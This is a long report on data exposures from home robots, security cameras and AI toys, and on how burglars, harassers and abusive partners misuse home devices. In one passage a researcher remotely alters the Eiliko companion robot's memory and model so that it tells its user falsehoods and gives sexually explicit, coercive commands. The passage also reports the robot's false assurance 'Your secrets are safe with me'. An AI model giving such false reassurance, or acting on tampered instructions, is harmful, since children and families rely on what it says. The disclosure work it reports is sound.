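In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took photos inside testers' homes. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, which hires workers around the world to label AI training data. Workers in Venezuela shared some of the images in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a young child.

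The 15 images came from at most 15 homes, but nobody has established how many other images the workers shared. HotHardware reports that iRobot had sent Scale AI more than two million images.

Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive and now the developer of the Familiar robot, said the images came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. iRobot declined to release the agreements for those images. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines what other testers had signed. Nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 came forward, and half a dozen of them shared similar versions of the company's general test agreement.

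Under that agreement, testers let iRobot use their text, video, images and audio for purposes including machine learning and object detection. The agreement did not explicitly say that other people would look at the images, but it promised that iRobot would vet its contractors and hold them to strict confidentiality. Greg, an engineer who was one of the testers, believed the company had broken this promise. Another tester, who worked in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly but objected that a contractor had been able to export the data.

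iRobot's spokesperson replied that tests involving image labelling had additional terms, and that the company could not be sure these testers had worked on the same project. Either explanation could be true, so the general agreement does not settle what the woman in the bathroom knew. It does show that a tester could read the main document carefully and still not learn that a stranger might see the pictures.

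One resident's signature is also weak evidence that the others consented. iRobot encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the spaces where the robot operated. That is difficult in a family home, especially when the robot moves by itself. Privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn objected to making one person responsible for consenting on behalf of the whole household.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after MIT Technology Review asked about the images. It said it had notified the people whose photographs were among the 15, but did not answer when asked whether it would notify other participants. The workers had posted the images in groups where they discussed their jobs, and neither report describes anyone using them to find or harass the people shown. A photograph of a bathroom with no date or address reveals almost nothing about when a home is empty. For the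 woman in it, that is unlikely to be much comfort.

### Early warnings about home robots

Years before the Romo case, researchers had shown that attackers could use a home robot to spy on people. In 2017 the security firm IOActive tested Pepper and NAO, two humanoids from Japan's SoftBank, and the Alpha robots from UBTech, which has since announced the Uworld U1. According to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), IOActive found that an attacker could make Pepper and NAO record sound and video and secretly send the recordings to an outside server. The Alpha robots stored and transmitted sensitive information unencrypted.

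IOActive warned the manufacturers in January 2017. When it published the technical details in August, it saw little sign that they had fixed the more than 50 vulnerabilities it had demonstrated, some in industrial robots. SoftBank had promised updates but had not yet released any. UBTech did not respond to questions from the press.

Enabot, which now sells the EBO Max, acted on a similar warning about an earlier wheeled robot, the Ebo Air. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes tests by the security laboratory Modux. Every Ebo Air had the same default administrator password. An attacker on the home's Wi-Fi could use it to drive the robot, record video and speak through it without the owner's knowledge. Modux thought control from outside the home might also be possible but did not achieve it.

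An attacker would first have to get onto the Wi-Fi, which would deter a distant stranger more than a former partner, a lodger or a regular guest, who may already have the password. Modux also found that a factory reset left the Wi-Fi password on the robot, where a second-hand buyer might recover it. Enabot fixed both problems by shutting off the remote-login service, which the robot did not need, and correcting the reset.

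Which? used the case to argue for a British law against weak default passwords, which has since passed. The ban addresses the Ebo Air's main flaw but would not have prevented the Romo's, because Azdoufal's token was unique to his robot. DJI's mistake was in what its servers let him do with that token.

### Presence without an address

The table compares what each exposure could reveal. None of the reports on these cases describes a burglary or stalking that followed, but hackers harassed people through hijacked Ecovacs vacuums in 2024.

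| Case | Presence, schedule or speech | Scale | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Current cleaning activity and floor plans; potentially live video and sound | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | None confirmed; DJI mentioned a few unexplained "potential exceptions" |
| Meari cameras, 2026 | Motion alerts with pictures; rough location | Possibly over 1 million devices; more than 2,000 observed | None reported |
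| Dreamehome, 2026 | Live video and sound | No figure published | None reported |
| Unsecured cameras found by Bitsight | Live view of a room | Over 40,000 cameras, not all in homes | Unknown |
| Wyze, 2024 | Preview images and some recorded videos | 13,000 recipients; number of homes unclear | 1,504 users tapped on images; no later harm reported |
| iRobot test images, 2020 | Still pictures of rooms and people | 15 known images | Workers shared them online; no harassment reported |
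| Pepper, NAO and Alpha, 2017 | Covert sound and video from Pepper and NAO; unencrypted data from Alpha | Laboratory tests | None reported |
| Ebo Air | Live video and sound from a robot that moves | Every unit had the flaw | None reported |

In the larger exposures, an outsider could often learn what was happening in a home but not its street address. This gave households some protection from burglars, though much less from people who already knew them. A companion robot's maker may hold both kinds of information, as Intuition Robotics does for ElliQ's users. If both leaked together, households would lose that protection.

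## What have AI toys and companion robots already exposed?

In 2026, the public learned that outsiders could reach records of children's conversations with toys at three companies: Bondu in January, Miko in February and Energize Lab, the maker of Eiliko, in October. A transcript of such a conversation may include both the family's name and their plans for next week, details that rarely come with a leaked picture of an empty living room.

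### Bondu's open console

Bondu sells a plush dinosaur that uses AI to chat with children aged three to nine. Parents and company staff could review the conversations in a web console. According to Intelligibberish's *An AI Dinosaur Toy Exposed 50,000 Children's Private Conversations*, the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis examined the toy to find out how safe such products were for their own children. Within minutes, they found that they could log in to the console with any Gmail account and see other families' records.

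Bondu's system, like that of DJI's Romo, accepted a valid login without checking which records that user was allowed to open. Azdoufal had to write a program to exploit DJI's mistake, but exploiting Bondu's took only a web browser.

The console held about 50,000 transcripts. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that they came from virtually every child who had used the toy. The figure counts conversations, but the title of an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), is easy to misread as a count of children. A child who talked to the dinosaur once a day for two months would account for about 60 transcripts.

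The exposed records also included information that identified the children. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* lists names, birth dates, family details and preferences. Intelligibberish, which relies on other people's reporting, also lists daily routines, a location estimated from the internet address, and the toy's battery level and online status.

The last two are the closest to occupancy data, but they are hard to interpret. A toy left switched on will probably stay online after the family goes out. A battery that drains every afternoon and recharges every night is better evidence, since somebody has to put the toy on its charger. If the toy is offline for a week, the family may have gone away, or the child may have got bored with it.

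According to HotHardware, Bondu shut down the console quickly after the researchers reported the flaw, and said it had found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' own access. That assurance is more credible than it would be for a database with no login, because every visitor had to use a Google account. Bondu could have checked which accounts had opened the console if it kept a log.

Malwarebytes notes that Bondu's safety information described 18 months of testing behind the toy's "safety and behavior systems" but did not mention security or privacy. Safe behavior and data security are separate problems, since a toy can refuse to discuss knives with a four-year-old while its maker leaves the whole conversation open to strangers.

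### Miko's half of the conversation

US senators brought to light a data exposure at Miko, which makes a talking toy robot. In a letter of 11 February 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Miko had left a database open to the public, and that it seemed to hold all of the toy's spoken replies. According to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026), the senators' staff found that anyone could download the toy's side of thousands of conversations.

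The files contained the toy's voice, so nobody could have used them to imitate a child's. But they often included children's names and details of their conversations. This is predictable, because conversational software tends to repeat what people tell it when confirming what they said or asking a follow-up question. For example, if a robot replied, "Goodnight, Emma! Have fun at Grandma's tomorrow," anyone who heard it would learn the child's name, that she was going to bed and where she expected to be the next day.

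Many replies would reveal far less. "That's great, tell me more" shows only that somebody was probably talking to the toy. Even a specific reply is only indirect evidence of what a child said or did, since speech recognition can mishear the child and the software may treat a pretend trip as a real one. A listener who heard both sides of the conversation could often tell that the trip was pretend.

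The AI-generated summary of another OECD entry, *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* (2026), describes a federal investigation into the incident. That may overstate what happened, because a letter from two senators is not a regulator's investigation.

### Eiliko's profiles and search

The Eiliko exposure was much larger and included profiles of users that Energize Lab's software had built by analysing their conversations. The profiles recorded names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of them belonged to children, and the largest share of the data came from the United States. According to TechSpot, Azdoufal said the profiles were stored alongside email addresses, internet addresses and a searchable database of conversations.

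One profile described Lucy, a 52-year-old customer service worker, as "kind, empathetic, hardworking" and noted that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". TechSpot warns that such details could help attackers find and manipulate scam targets. A burglar or stalker might also take "isolated" as a hint that Lucy lives alone, though these details don't show when she is out.

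Azdoufal demonstrated the search function by entering "suicide", which retrieved passages in which users asked about death. Searching for "holiday" or "airport" would presumably have worked too. If one conversation in a thousand mentioned an upcoming trip, the database would have contained 13,000 such conversations. A search for "holiday" would also return memories of past holidays and made-up stories, so someone would still have to sort the results, though a language model could do much of that.

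The Verge's reporter, identified as Sean Hollister in LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), tested whether Azdoufal could also retrieve a new user's conversation. Hollister bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the complete transcript. Hollister had asked the robot whether it shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." That reassurance was false, and the language model had produced it as it would any other line of dialogue.

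This test covered only one robot, but it showed that the database was updated in close to real time. An intruder who kept checking for new transcripts could have learned that somebody had been talking to a particular robot a few minutes earlier, and so was probably at home.

*Roboti Eiliko tajno špijunirali decu i izgovarali opasne naredbe* (2026), a Serbian news report, states that the transcripts went to servers in China in real time. TechSpot says only that the robot "can store conversations on servers in China". The Romo case showed that a server's location does little to keep intruders out.

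Energize Lab's service also stored photographs of children and short audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. Some of the images were unencrypted. The company sells a larger robot related to Eiliko that has a camera. Most of the audio TechSpot describes was brief commands to the robots, but one longer recording had a baby crying in the background. A sound like that can reveal a household member who has never spoken to the robot and has no profile.

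### The robot that called its owner Martha

Azdoufal also remotely altered the memory of Hollister's Eiliko and the way its language model responded. The robot then started calling Hollister "Martha" and said that a car crash had killed Hollister's parents and that the Earth was flat. When Hollister cited a teacher who disagreed, it replied, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself."

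Some safeguards still worked. The robot advised against getting into a stranger's car, and when Hollister asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. In a later test, Hollister reconnected the toy to the internet at Azdoufal's request, and it then gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once. The demonstration TechSpot describes involved only Hollister's robot, so that claim rests on Azdoufal's understanding of the system.

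This kind of control could also help an intruder learn when a home is empty. Someone who can only read transcripts has to wait for a person to mention a trip, but someone who can alter the robot's responses might make it ask a child when the family is going away, or what time a parent gets home from work, and then read the answer in the transcript. Adults might find such questions odd, but a young child would probably answer them. Azdoufal demonstrated remote control and rapid access to transcripts separately, and there is no report that he or anyone else combined them in this way.

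Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, according to TechSpot, so customers can't easily tell whether the company has fixed every security hole or whether anyone reached the data before Azdoufal did. Bondu did give parents an answer about earlier access to its data.

### Absences, bedtimes and travel plans

The published examples from these cases are mostly about feelings, families and beliefs, and none is a conversation about an empty house. The table therefore separates what people reported about the records from what someone could plausibly have inferred from them.

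| | Bondu | Miko | Eiliko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported contents that bear on presence | Transcripts, daily routines, online status, battery level | The toy's spoken replies, often with names and details | Transcripts available within minutes, profiles, some audio and photographs |
| Absences (inferred) | Several days offline or without a conversation | A gap in the replies, if the files carried dates | Several days without a new transcript |
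| Bedtimes (inferred) | A child's remarks, or the usual time of the last conversation | Replies that say goodnight | Remarks about bed, or the usual time of the last conversation |
| Travel plans (inferred) | A child's remarks about a trip | Only if the toy repeated the plan | Remarks about a trip, which an intruder could search for |
| Reported clues to who and where | Names, birth dates, family details, rough location | Children's names | Names, birthdays, email and internet addresses |
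| Known misuse | None, according to Bondu | None reported | None reported |

The inferences about travel plans and bedtimes are the strongest, because a family only has to mention them once. In tens of thousands of conversations with children under ten, someone very likely talked about going to bed or visiting relatives.

Absences are harder to infer from a toy's silence. Eiliko's own figures give about 190 conversations per robot, or roughly one every other day for a household that had owned one for a year, so one quiet afternoon is almost no evidence that the family is away. A quiet week is stronger evidence. A family that is at home and uses the robot on a random half of all days will leave it untouched for a whole week less than 1 per cent of the time. If that family also spends four weeks a year away, about nine in ten silent weeks would be real absences.

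That estimate fails if people lose interest in the robot, as they do with toys. If one household in ten has put its robot away for good, those robots are silent every week, and the share of all silent weeks in which the household is really away falls to about 44 per cent. An intruder could avoid most of these errors by ignoring robots that had been quiet for months. A sudden silence after daily use would be much better evidence of an absence, especially if a child had just mentioned packing.

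A burglar would then have to find the house. The fields reported in these cases do not include a street address, and an IP address usually gives only a rough location. But the Eiliko profiles combined names, occupations and email addresses, which might often be enough to find a person's home through public records or social media. A first name in a Miko audio file would rarely be enough on its own.

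Someone who already knows the family could more easily tell which records belong to it. A relative or former partner could pick out the right Bondu transcripts from a child's name and birth date. A recent guest who had used the home's Wi-Fi could have noted its internet address and searched for it in Eiliko's data, at least until the internet provider changed the address.

### Earlier warnings and Amazon's response

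The people known to have reached these records are security researchers and Senate staff, who publicised the flaws. Others had found similar weaknesses before 2026. Enabot's Ebo Air had problems, and researchers at the security company Kaspersky found several vulnerabilities in an educational robot that supports video calls. Securelist's *An educational robot security research*, whose subtitle refers to "chatting with random kids around the world", describes these vulnerabilities. Colleagues had lent the researchers the robot to check that a toy their own children played with was secure. A flaw in video calls differs from a leaked transcript because a stranger may be able to see the room and ask the child who else is at home.

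In December 2026, Amazon began pulling many AI toys from its store and announced stricter safety checks for AI products aimed at children. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares the new screening to the kind Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Toys can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to data, such as what they say to children, so the decision is not evidence of another leak.

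How well these checks protect household data will depend on whether Amazon examines the makers' servers as well as the toys. Bondu's flaw was in a website, so an inspector could take apart one of its dinosaurs and find nothing wrong. A better test would be to register two toys to separate accounts and try to read one child's conversations from the other account. Amazon would have to repeat the test, because a company can change its servers after a toy has passed. The maker of a toy that Amazon has removed may still hold transcripts from families who already own one.

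## Have burglars and stalkers used data from home devices?

Strangers and company employees have used home cameras to watch people in their bedrooms, taunt their children and send armed police to their doors, and some went to prison for it. But none of the court cases, regulatory filings, crime surveys and news reports discussed below describes a burglar who used data from the victim's own device to choose a home or time a break-in. Local court files may still contain such a case, since few burglary prosecutions attract national attention.

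### How burglars choose a home

*Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (Blevins, Kuhns and Lee, 2012) surveyed 422 men and women in prison for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. Forty-one per cent said their burglaries were mostly spur-of-the-moment, 12 per cent said they typically planned them, and 37 per cent said it varied. When they did plan a burglary, nearly half said they carried it out within a day. Burglars who act that quickly have little use for a month of activity logs.

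Just over a third of the burglars collected information about a target first, and just under a third spent time watching the place. Slightly fewer than one in five got information from an insider or informant, and about as many from a friend. A household's leaked schedule would be most useful to these burglars, because it could replace the tip.

The survey may understate how many burglars plan carefully, because only 28 per cent of the prisoners invited took part and all of them had been caught. In their conclusion, the researchers also write that about two-thirds of burglars act on the spur of the moment, which does not match their own results. Security Magazine's *Study Says Convicted Burglars Confirm Value of Alarms, Other Deterrents* reports that an alarm-industry foundation paid for the research. This is a reason for caution about the finding that an alarm would send 60 per cent of burglars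 elsewhere, but the industry had a less obvious interest in how long burglars spend planning.

Even impulsive burglars care whether anyone is home. The prisoners said that finding people inside the building was one of their main reasons for moving on to another target. Palmer, Holmes and Hollin (2002) surveyed 86 male burglars in Britain and also found that occupancy influenced their choice of target, along with surveillance, accessibility and security.

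Blevins and colleagues review earlier interviews about how burglars check whether anyone is home. Some ring the doorbell several times, and others find the household's phone number and call, with a story ready in case someone answers. They also notice uncollected newspapers, or windows shut on a hot day with no air conditioning running. But fewer than a third of the 422 prisoners said they considered a full mailbox or newspapers in the driveway.

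Catalano (2010), in *Victimization During Household Burglary*, estimated that a household member was present in 27.6 per cent of the 3.7 million burglaries a year in the United States between 2003 and 2007, but in only 15.5 per cent of those where burglars forced their way in. These estimates come from a survey in which about 40,000 households were interviewed twice a year, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Household Members Experienced Violence*. They include cases where residents came home during the burglary, so burglars knowingly entered occupied homes even less often than these figures suggest.

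To estimate how strongly burglars prefer empty homes, we need to know how often homes are empty. If the average American home were empty 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure), Catalano's numbers would mean that burglars were about six times as likely to strike in an hour when a home was empty as in an hour when someone was in. For forced entries, they would be about 13 times as likely.

Figures for England and Wales are very different. *Almost two thirds of burglaries happen while someone is at home* cites Office for National Statistics figures that put the share at 64 per cent, up from 57 per cent a decade earlier. On the same invented assumption, an empty hour there would be only about 1.3 times as risky as an occupied one. The two countries may count burglaries differently, and the time of day probably matters too. ClearScore's *Burglary Statistics UK* reports that 59.3 per cent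 of burglaries in the year to March 2024 happened in the dark, when more people are at home. A burglar who enters at three in the morning may be relying on the residents being asleep, in which case a log of their bedtimes would be more useful than a list of their holidays.

### Cameras in the bushes and photos from the beach

Some burglars do use electronic surveillance, but they bring their own equipment. WSVN, a Florida television station, reports that a home in Braintree, Massachusetts, was burgled while the family was on vacation. Two weeks later, a neighbour noticed a wireless camera with leaves glued to it, pointed at the home from the bushes across the street. Police linked the camera to an international theft group.

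The camera's position suggests that the thieves wanted to know who was home and when. A hacked doorbell camera could have shown them the same thing, but planting their own required no password or technical skill. The practice dates back to at least 2013, when the security writer Bruce Schneier described it in *Thieves Use Video Camera to Stake Out Properties*. One of his readers was surprised that more burglars had not tried it.

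A signal jammer disrupts a wireless camera's connection, which may keep a burglar out of the recording, but the burglar can't use it to find out whether anyone is home. Burglars were disabling security equipment long before wireless cameras became common. About one in five of the prisoners in the American survey said they had cut telephone or alarm wires before a burglary.

People also reveal their own absences. In Particle.news' *Ex-Burglar Details How Social Media and Simple Home Cues Invite Break-Ins*, former burglar Michael Fraser says offenders look at public holiday photos and check-ins to learn when a home is empty, and he warns about calendars visible from outside. This is one man's account, with no estimate of how many burglars do this. If he is right, some burglars already use information about planned absences when it is easy to get.

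Home devices can also help police catch burglary suspects. In Surfside, California, a camera alerted a resident that people were inside the home, and police arrested two men. The police chief said the police might not have caught them without the camera, according to the City of Seal Beach's *Residential Burglary Suspects Arrested in Surfside*.

### Is knocking easier than hacking?

A sceptic would argue that burglars have no reason to learn hacking when they can ring a doorbell to check whether anyone is home. Breaking into an account takes skill and adds a second crime, and the data may be out of date or lack an address. The survey of prisoners supports this view, since few of them usually planned their burglaries, and most of the planning took very little time.

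Knocking has become riskier, though, because a video doorbell can record the burglar's face. Most of the prisoners said they considered cameras, among other things. A burglar can check a leaked record without the risk of being filmed at the house.

A burglar could buy data that someone else had stolen in bulk, rather than hack devices himself. The best evidence on the cost of bulk theft comes from *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), which the US Federal Trade Commission filed against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. It describes credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from one service on another. In 2019, a Ring employee wrote that the company had allowed thousands of login attempts per second from a single internet address, when about six a day would have been appropriate. The employee wrote that slowing attackers down would destroy their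 "economic model of cheap and fast bulk verification".

Even with cheap access to accounts, a local burglar would have very few nearby targets. According to the FTC, attackers got into the accounts of more than 55,000 of Ring's American customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Catalano counted about 117 million US households, so roughly one in 2,100 was affected. A town of 20,000 households would contain about nine of them. If each family went away for two weeks a year, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the nine was away in a given week. Nationwide, about 2,100 of the 55,000 would be away that week.

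Such a list would therefore be worth more to a travelling crew, or to someone who sold it region by region, than to a burglar looking for a house within walking distance. Some of the prisoners said they had driven as far as 250 miles. AI search would make it easier to find the 2,100 absent families in a pile of transcripts, but a burglar would still have to drive to a house, get in and sell what they stole. The sceptic is probably right about most burglars today. Bulk data matters more for the minority who plan, and the planted camera in Braintree suggests that some of them will go to considerable trouble to learn when a family is out.

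Victims would not necessarily know if burglars or stalkers had already used data from their home devices. According to Catalano's figures, victims who were out during a burglary did not know in 31 per cent of cases whether it happened by day or by night.

### The vacuums that shouted

Harassment is much easier to notice. In May 2024, someone took control of at least three Deebot X2 robot vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, within about a week. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* reports that Daniel Swenson, an owner in Minnesota, first heard something like "a broken-up radio signal" and then what might have been a voice. The robot then shouted racial slurs, and Swenson moved it to the garage.

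Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that hackers used another X2 to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home on the same day, while shouting abuse through its speaker. Five days later, a third robot shouted slurs at its owners in El Paso until they unplugged it. The total number of hijacked robots is unknown. Techdirt's *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users* names no suspect. It quotes Ecovacs assuring customers that its products offer "a high level of security in daily life".

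Whoever did this evidently wanted to frighten or upset people. Australia's ABC News had shown that an outsider could watch live images from an Ecovacs vacuum, so the intruder could also have used the robots to spy. Swenson worried about this because his youngest children showered in the room where the family kept the robot. An intruder who wanted to learn the family's routine would have kept quiet, so known cases probably overrepresent intruders who wanted attention relative to those who wanted information.

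### From a reused password to a street address

According to the FTC, attackers who got into Ring accounts shouted racial slurs at children, sexually propositioned people and threatened to hurt a family if it did not pay a ransom. Vice reports that some attackers kept their access for more than a month. That is long enough to learn a household's routine, but the harassment the FTC describes did not require knowing it.

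In May 2019, Ring began offering customers two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Fewer than 2 per cent used it that year, because Ring left it optional and did little to encourage it. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and tighten its security to settle the FTC's case, which also covered spying by Ring staff. The FTC later sent 117,044 payments.

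One group used stolen passwords for swatting, making hoax emergency calls to send armed police to people's homes. In November 2020, Kya Nelson and others took control of a dozen Ring cameras across the United States in a week, according to the indictment. Nelson obtained the passwords to strangers' Yahoo email accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Man Sentenced to More Than 3½ Years in Prison*. The group checked whether the same email address and password also opened a Ring account, gathered more information about the owner, and called the police in the owner's area.

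In West Covina, California, the caller pretended to be a child whose parents were drinking and firing guns in the house. Police ordered the residents out at gunpoint while Nelson taunted the officers through the doorbell camera. The group streamed these police responses live on social media, so they wanted to frighten people and have others watch. The hoax worked best when people were home, but the department does not say whether the group checked first.

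Before the calls, the group had to get from a stolen password to a street address so that they could send police to the victim's home. This step is the most important part of the case for burglary, because a burglar who started with leaked data would also have to find the address. These offenders did so repeatedly within a week.

A judge sentenced Nelson to 44 months in prison in 2025. His co-conspirator, James McCarty, had received seven years in 2024, but that sentence also covered hoax calls to two high schools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kayenta Resident Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison for Making Hoax Calls*.

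### Selling what the cameras saw

South Korean police arrested four people in 2025 over the hacking of 120,000 cameras in homes, businesses, hospitals and saunas. The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) reports that the suspects, who worked separately, got in through weak passwords with repeated characters or sequential numbers. Two of them sold sexual footage to a foreign website. Three suspects were still in custody in December 2025, facing further charges of creating or selling sexually exploitative material, some of it involving children.

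Yoon (2025), in *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content*, reports that the suspects hacked 63,000, 70,000, 15,000 and 136 cameras. These add up to about 148,000, more than the 120,000 in the title, so some suspects presumably hacked the same cameras. The two sellers earned a total of 53 million won from the footage, or about 27 US cents for each camera they hacked. Such a low return is only worthwhile if hacking another camera takes almost no effort or money. Presumably most of the cameras produced nothing they could sell.

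Another South Korean hacker asked for 0.1 bitcoin for one day of footage from a single home. He had broken into wall-mounted panels that residents of 638 apartment complexes used to control video security and other functions, according to The Upgrade, a newsletter that cites the security company Bitdefender. More than 400,000 homes had these panels. He received four years in prison. Someone also posted a list of the apartment complexes online.

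These offenders wanted images, but a day of video from inside a named apartment complex also shows when the residents leave and return. A buyer could have used the same footage to learn when a home was empty.

### The installer and the engineer

Company staff can spy on customers without stealing their passwords. Telesforo Aviles, a technician for the US security company ADT, added his own email address to customers' accounts, either without telling them or after saying he needed to test the system. He noted which homes had attractive women and then watched them through their cameras. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021), he admitted opening about 200 accounts a total of more than 9,600 times in four and a half years, an average of nearly six times a day. A judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison.

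Aviles wanted sexual images, but a burglar could have used the same access. He had visited the homes, so he knew their addresses and layouts, and he could see at any moment whether anyone was in view. One woman told the court that what he did was arguably worse than having no alarm and being burgled.

The FTC says that until mid-2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could view and download any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Between June and August that year, one male employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", often for an hour or more a day. A female colleague noticed and reported him, but her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report further only after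 noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls". Ring then fired him.

Customers had named their cameras for their own convenience, and the employee used those names to search for cameras. The labels that some robots give to rooms could be misused in the same way.

The table sets out what each offender appears to have wanted.

| Case | Main aim | Scale | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
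| Ecovacs hijackings, 2024 | Fear | At least 3 vacuums | About a week | No suspect named |
| Ring account takeovers, 2019–20 | Mostly fear; money in one ransom threat | More than 55,000 customers | 15 months | $5.8 million settlement with Ring |
| Ring swatting, 2020 | Fear and an audience | A dozen cameras | One week | 44 months and seven years in prison |
| South Korean cameras, 2025 arrests | Images, partly for sale | 120,000 cameras | Not stated | Four arrests |
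| South Korean wall panels | Images for sale | More than 400,000 homes | Not stated | Four years in prison |
| ADT technician | Images | About 200 accounts | Four and a half years | 52 months in prison |
| Ring employee, 2017 | Images | At least 81 women | Three months | Dismissal |

In every case, the device could have revealed who was home, but the offenders seem to have cared whether anyone was home only because they needed somebody to watch or frighten. None of them is known to have worked out a household's routine for its own sake.

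The count of insider cases is almost certainly too low. The FTC says that Ring lacked basic ways to detect improper viewing before February 2019 and so does not know how often it happened. The company learned of the cases above and several others only because employees reported them. In January 2018, for example, a male employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings.

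In May 2018, another Ring employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings without her consent. He may well have known where she lived, unlike a stranger with a leaked password.

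## How do abusive partners use home devices?

The Ring customer's ex-husband got information about her recordings from an employee. Many abusive partners don't need anyone's help, because they installed the device, own the account or know the password. In interviews for *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), survivors of abuse and the advocates who support them described abusers who used doorbells, baby monitors, alarms and light bulbs, as well as gadgets made for spying.

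### Whose account is it?

Suppose one partner buys a doorbell camera, registers it on their phone and connects it to the Wi-Fi. That partner is now the account holder, while the other may have a guest login or none. If the account holder moves out and the camera stays, they can still control it from their new home, because the company's server will accept their login unless somebody changes the account.

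Changing one password may not be enough, because some devices give access to more than one account. A smart speaker, for example, may respond both to an Alexa account and to an Amazon Household, which links the accounts of people who live together. One survivor in the interviews had stayed in the family home with the children after a separation. The survivor's Amazon account was connected to all the smart devices in the house, but the doorbell also ran through the partner's Ring account. Amazon's staff said they could not unlink it without the password to that Ring account, so the survivor needed the partner's cooperation to lock the partner out. California has since created the device protection request, a legal way for survivors to ask a company to cut off an abuser's access.

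A partner who has left but kept the login to a companion robot, such as an EBO Max or a NEO, could still drive it from room to room.

### What 20 people described

Stephenson and colleagues carried out the interviews between June 2022 and April 2023. Three of the 20 participants were survivors, and the other 17 were advocates, including case managers, attorneys and technology consultants. Four of the advocates spoke together in a focus group. The researchers found the participants through eight American organisations that help victims, seven of them in the Midwest.

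Together, the participants described 39 instances of abuse. Each instance is one combination of a survivor, a device and a type of abuse, so a man who spied on his wife through a doorbell and also flickered her lights would count as two. The table shows how many participants mentioned each pattern, not how many instances there were.

| What abusers used | Participants, out of 20 | What they learned or did |
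|---|---|---|
| Hidden trackers in cars, bags and toys | 14 | Where the survivor went |
| Hidden cameras in the home | 13 | Who was home and what they were doing |
| Cameras, doorbells and baby monitors that the survivor knew about | 11 | Much the same, in the rooms or doorways they covered |
| Thermostats, lights, speakers and televisions | 7 | Disturbed the home |
| Logs and alerts from alarms, garage doors and motion-activated lights | 5 | When the survivor left and came back |
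| Known cameras or doorbells, after moving out | 4 | Who was home and who visited |
| Data on smart televisions, routers and speakers | 3 | Viewing, browsing and calendar entries |
| Locks and internet connections | 2 | Shut the survivor out or cut off help |
| A smart car's app | 1 | Where the car was |

The figure of seven should probably be six, because the researchers' list for that row names one advocate twice. By their breakdown, 15 participants mentioned misuse of ordinary home devices and 16 mentioned hidden cameras or trackers. These counts are too close to show which is more common, especially since focus group members heard one another's examples. The researchers warn against reading much into frequencies from so few people. In addition, most participants were white women in the Midwest.

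Garage doors and alarm systems sometimes revealed more than cameras about when people were home. An abuser who could see the garage door open or the alarm switch off knew when the survivor had gone out or come home. The abuser might use the same log a burglar would use to find an empty house to ask why somebody was an hour late. The survivor who compared this to jail was describing the combined effect of cameras, a garage door and an alarm system.

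In another case, an abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the survivor would be at the grocery store, then went there and confronted them. This is probably the study's closest case to misuse of a companion robot's memory. It required only one plan that the speaker had made available to someone else in the family, not a pattern of past behaviour.

Some abusers used home devices to frighten or exhaust their partners rather than to spy on them. One kept a survivor awake by flickering the lights, and others changed the heating or talked through a speaker. Someone set a survivor's nude photographs as the background on the home's screens. These acts required the same access as spying but were hard for the survivor to miss.

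### How survivors noticed

Survivors often became suspicious because the abuser knew something he shouldn't have, such as what they had said in private at home. They worked out how he could have heard it, and remembered the camera. One checked the settings of a Ring doorbell and found that the partner's phone was still authorised, although the partner had denied having access. Others asked a neighbour or a Wi-Fi technician to examine the router.

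In about half the interviews, participants also described accidental discoveries. An abuser's contacts appeared on a smart speaker, showing that his account was connected to it. A low-battery light revealed a hidden camera. A technician checking a router found cameras on the network that the survivor didn't know about.

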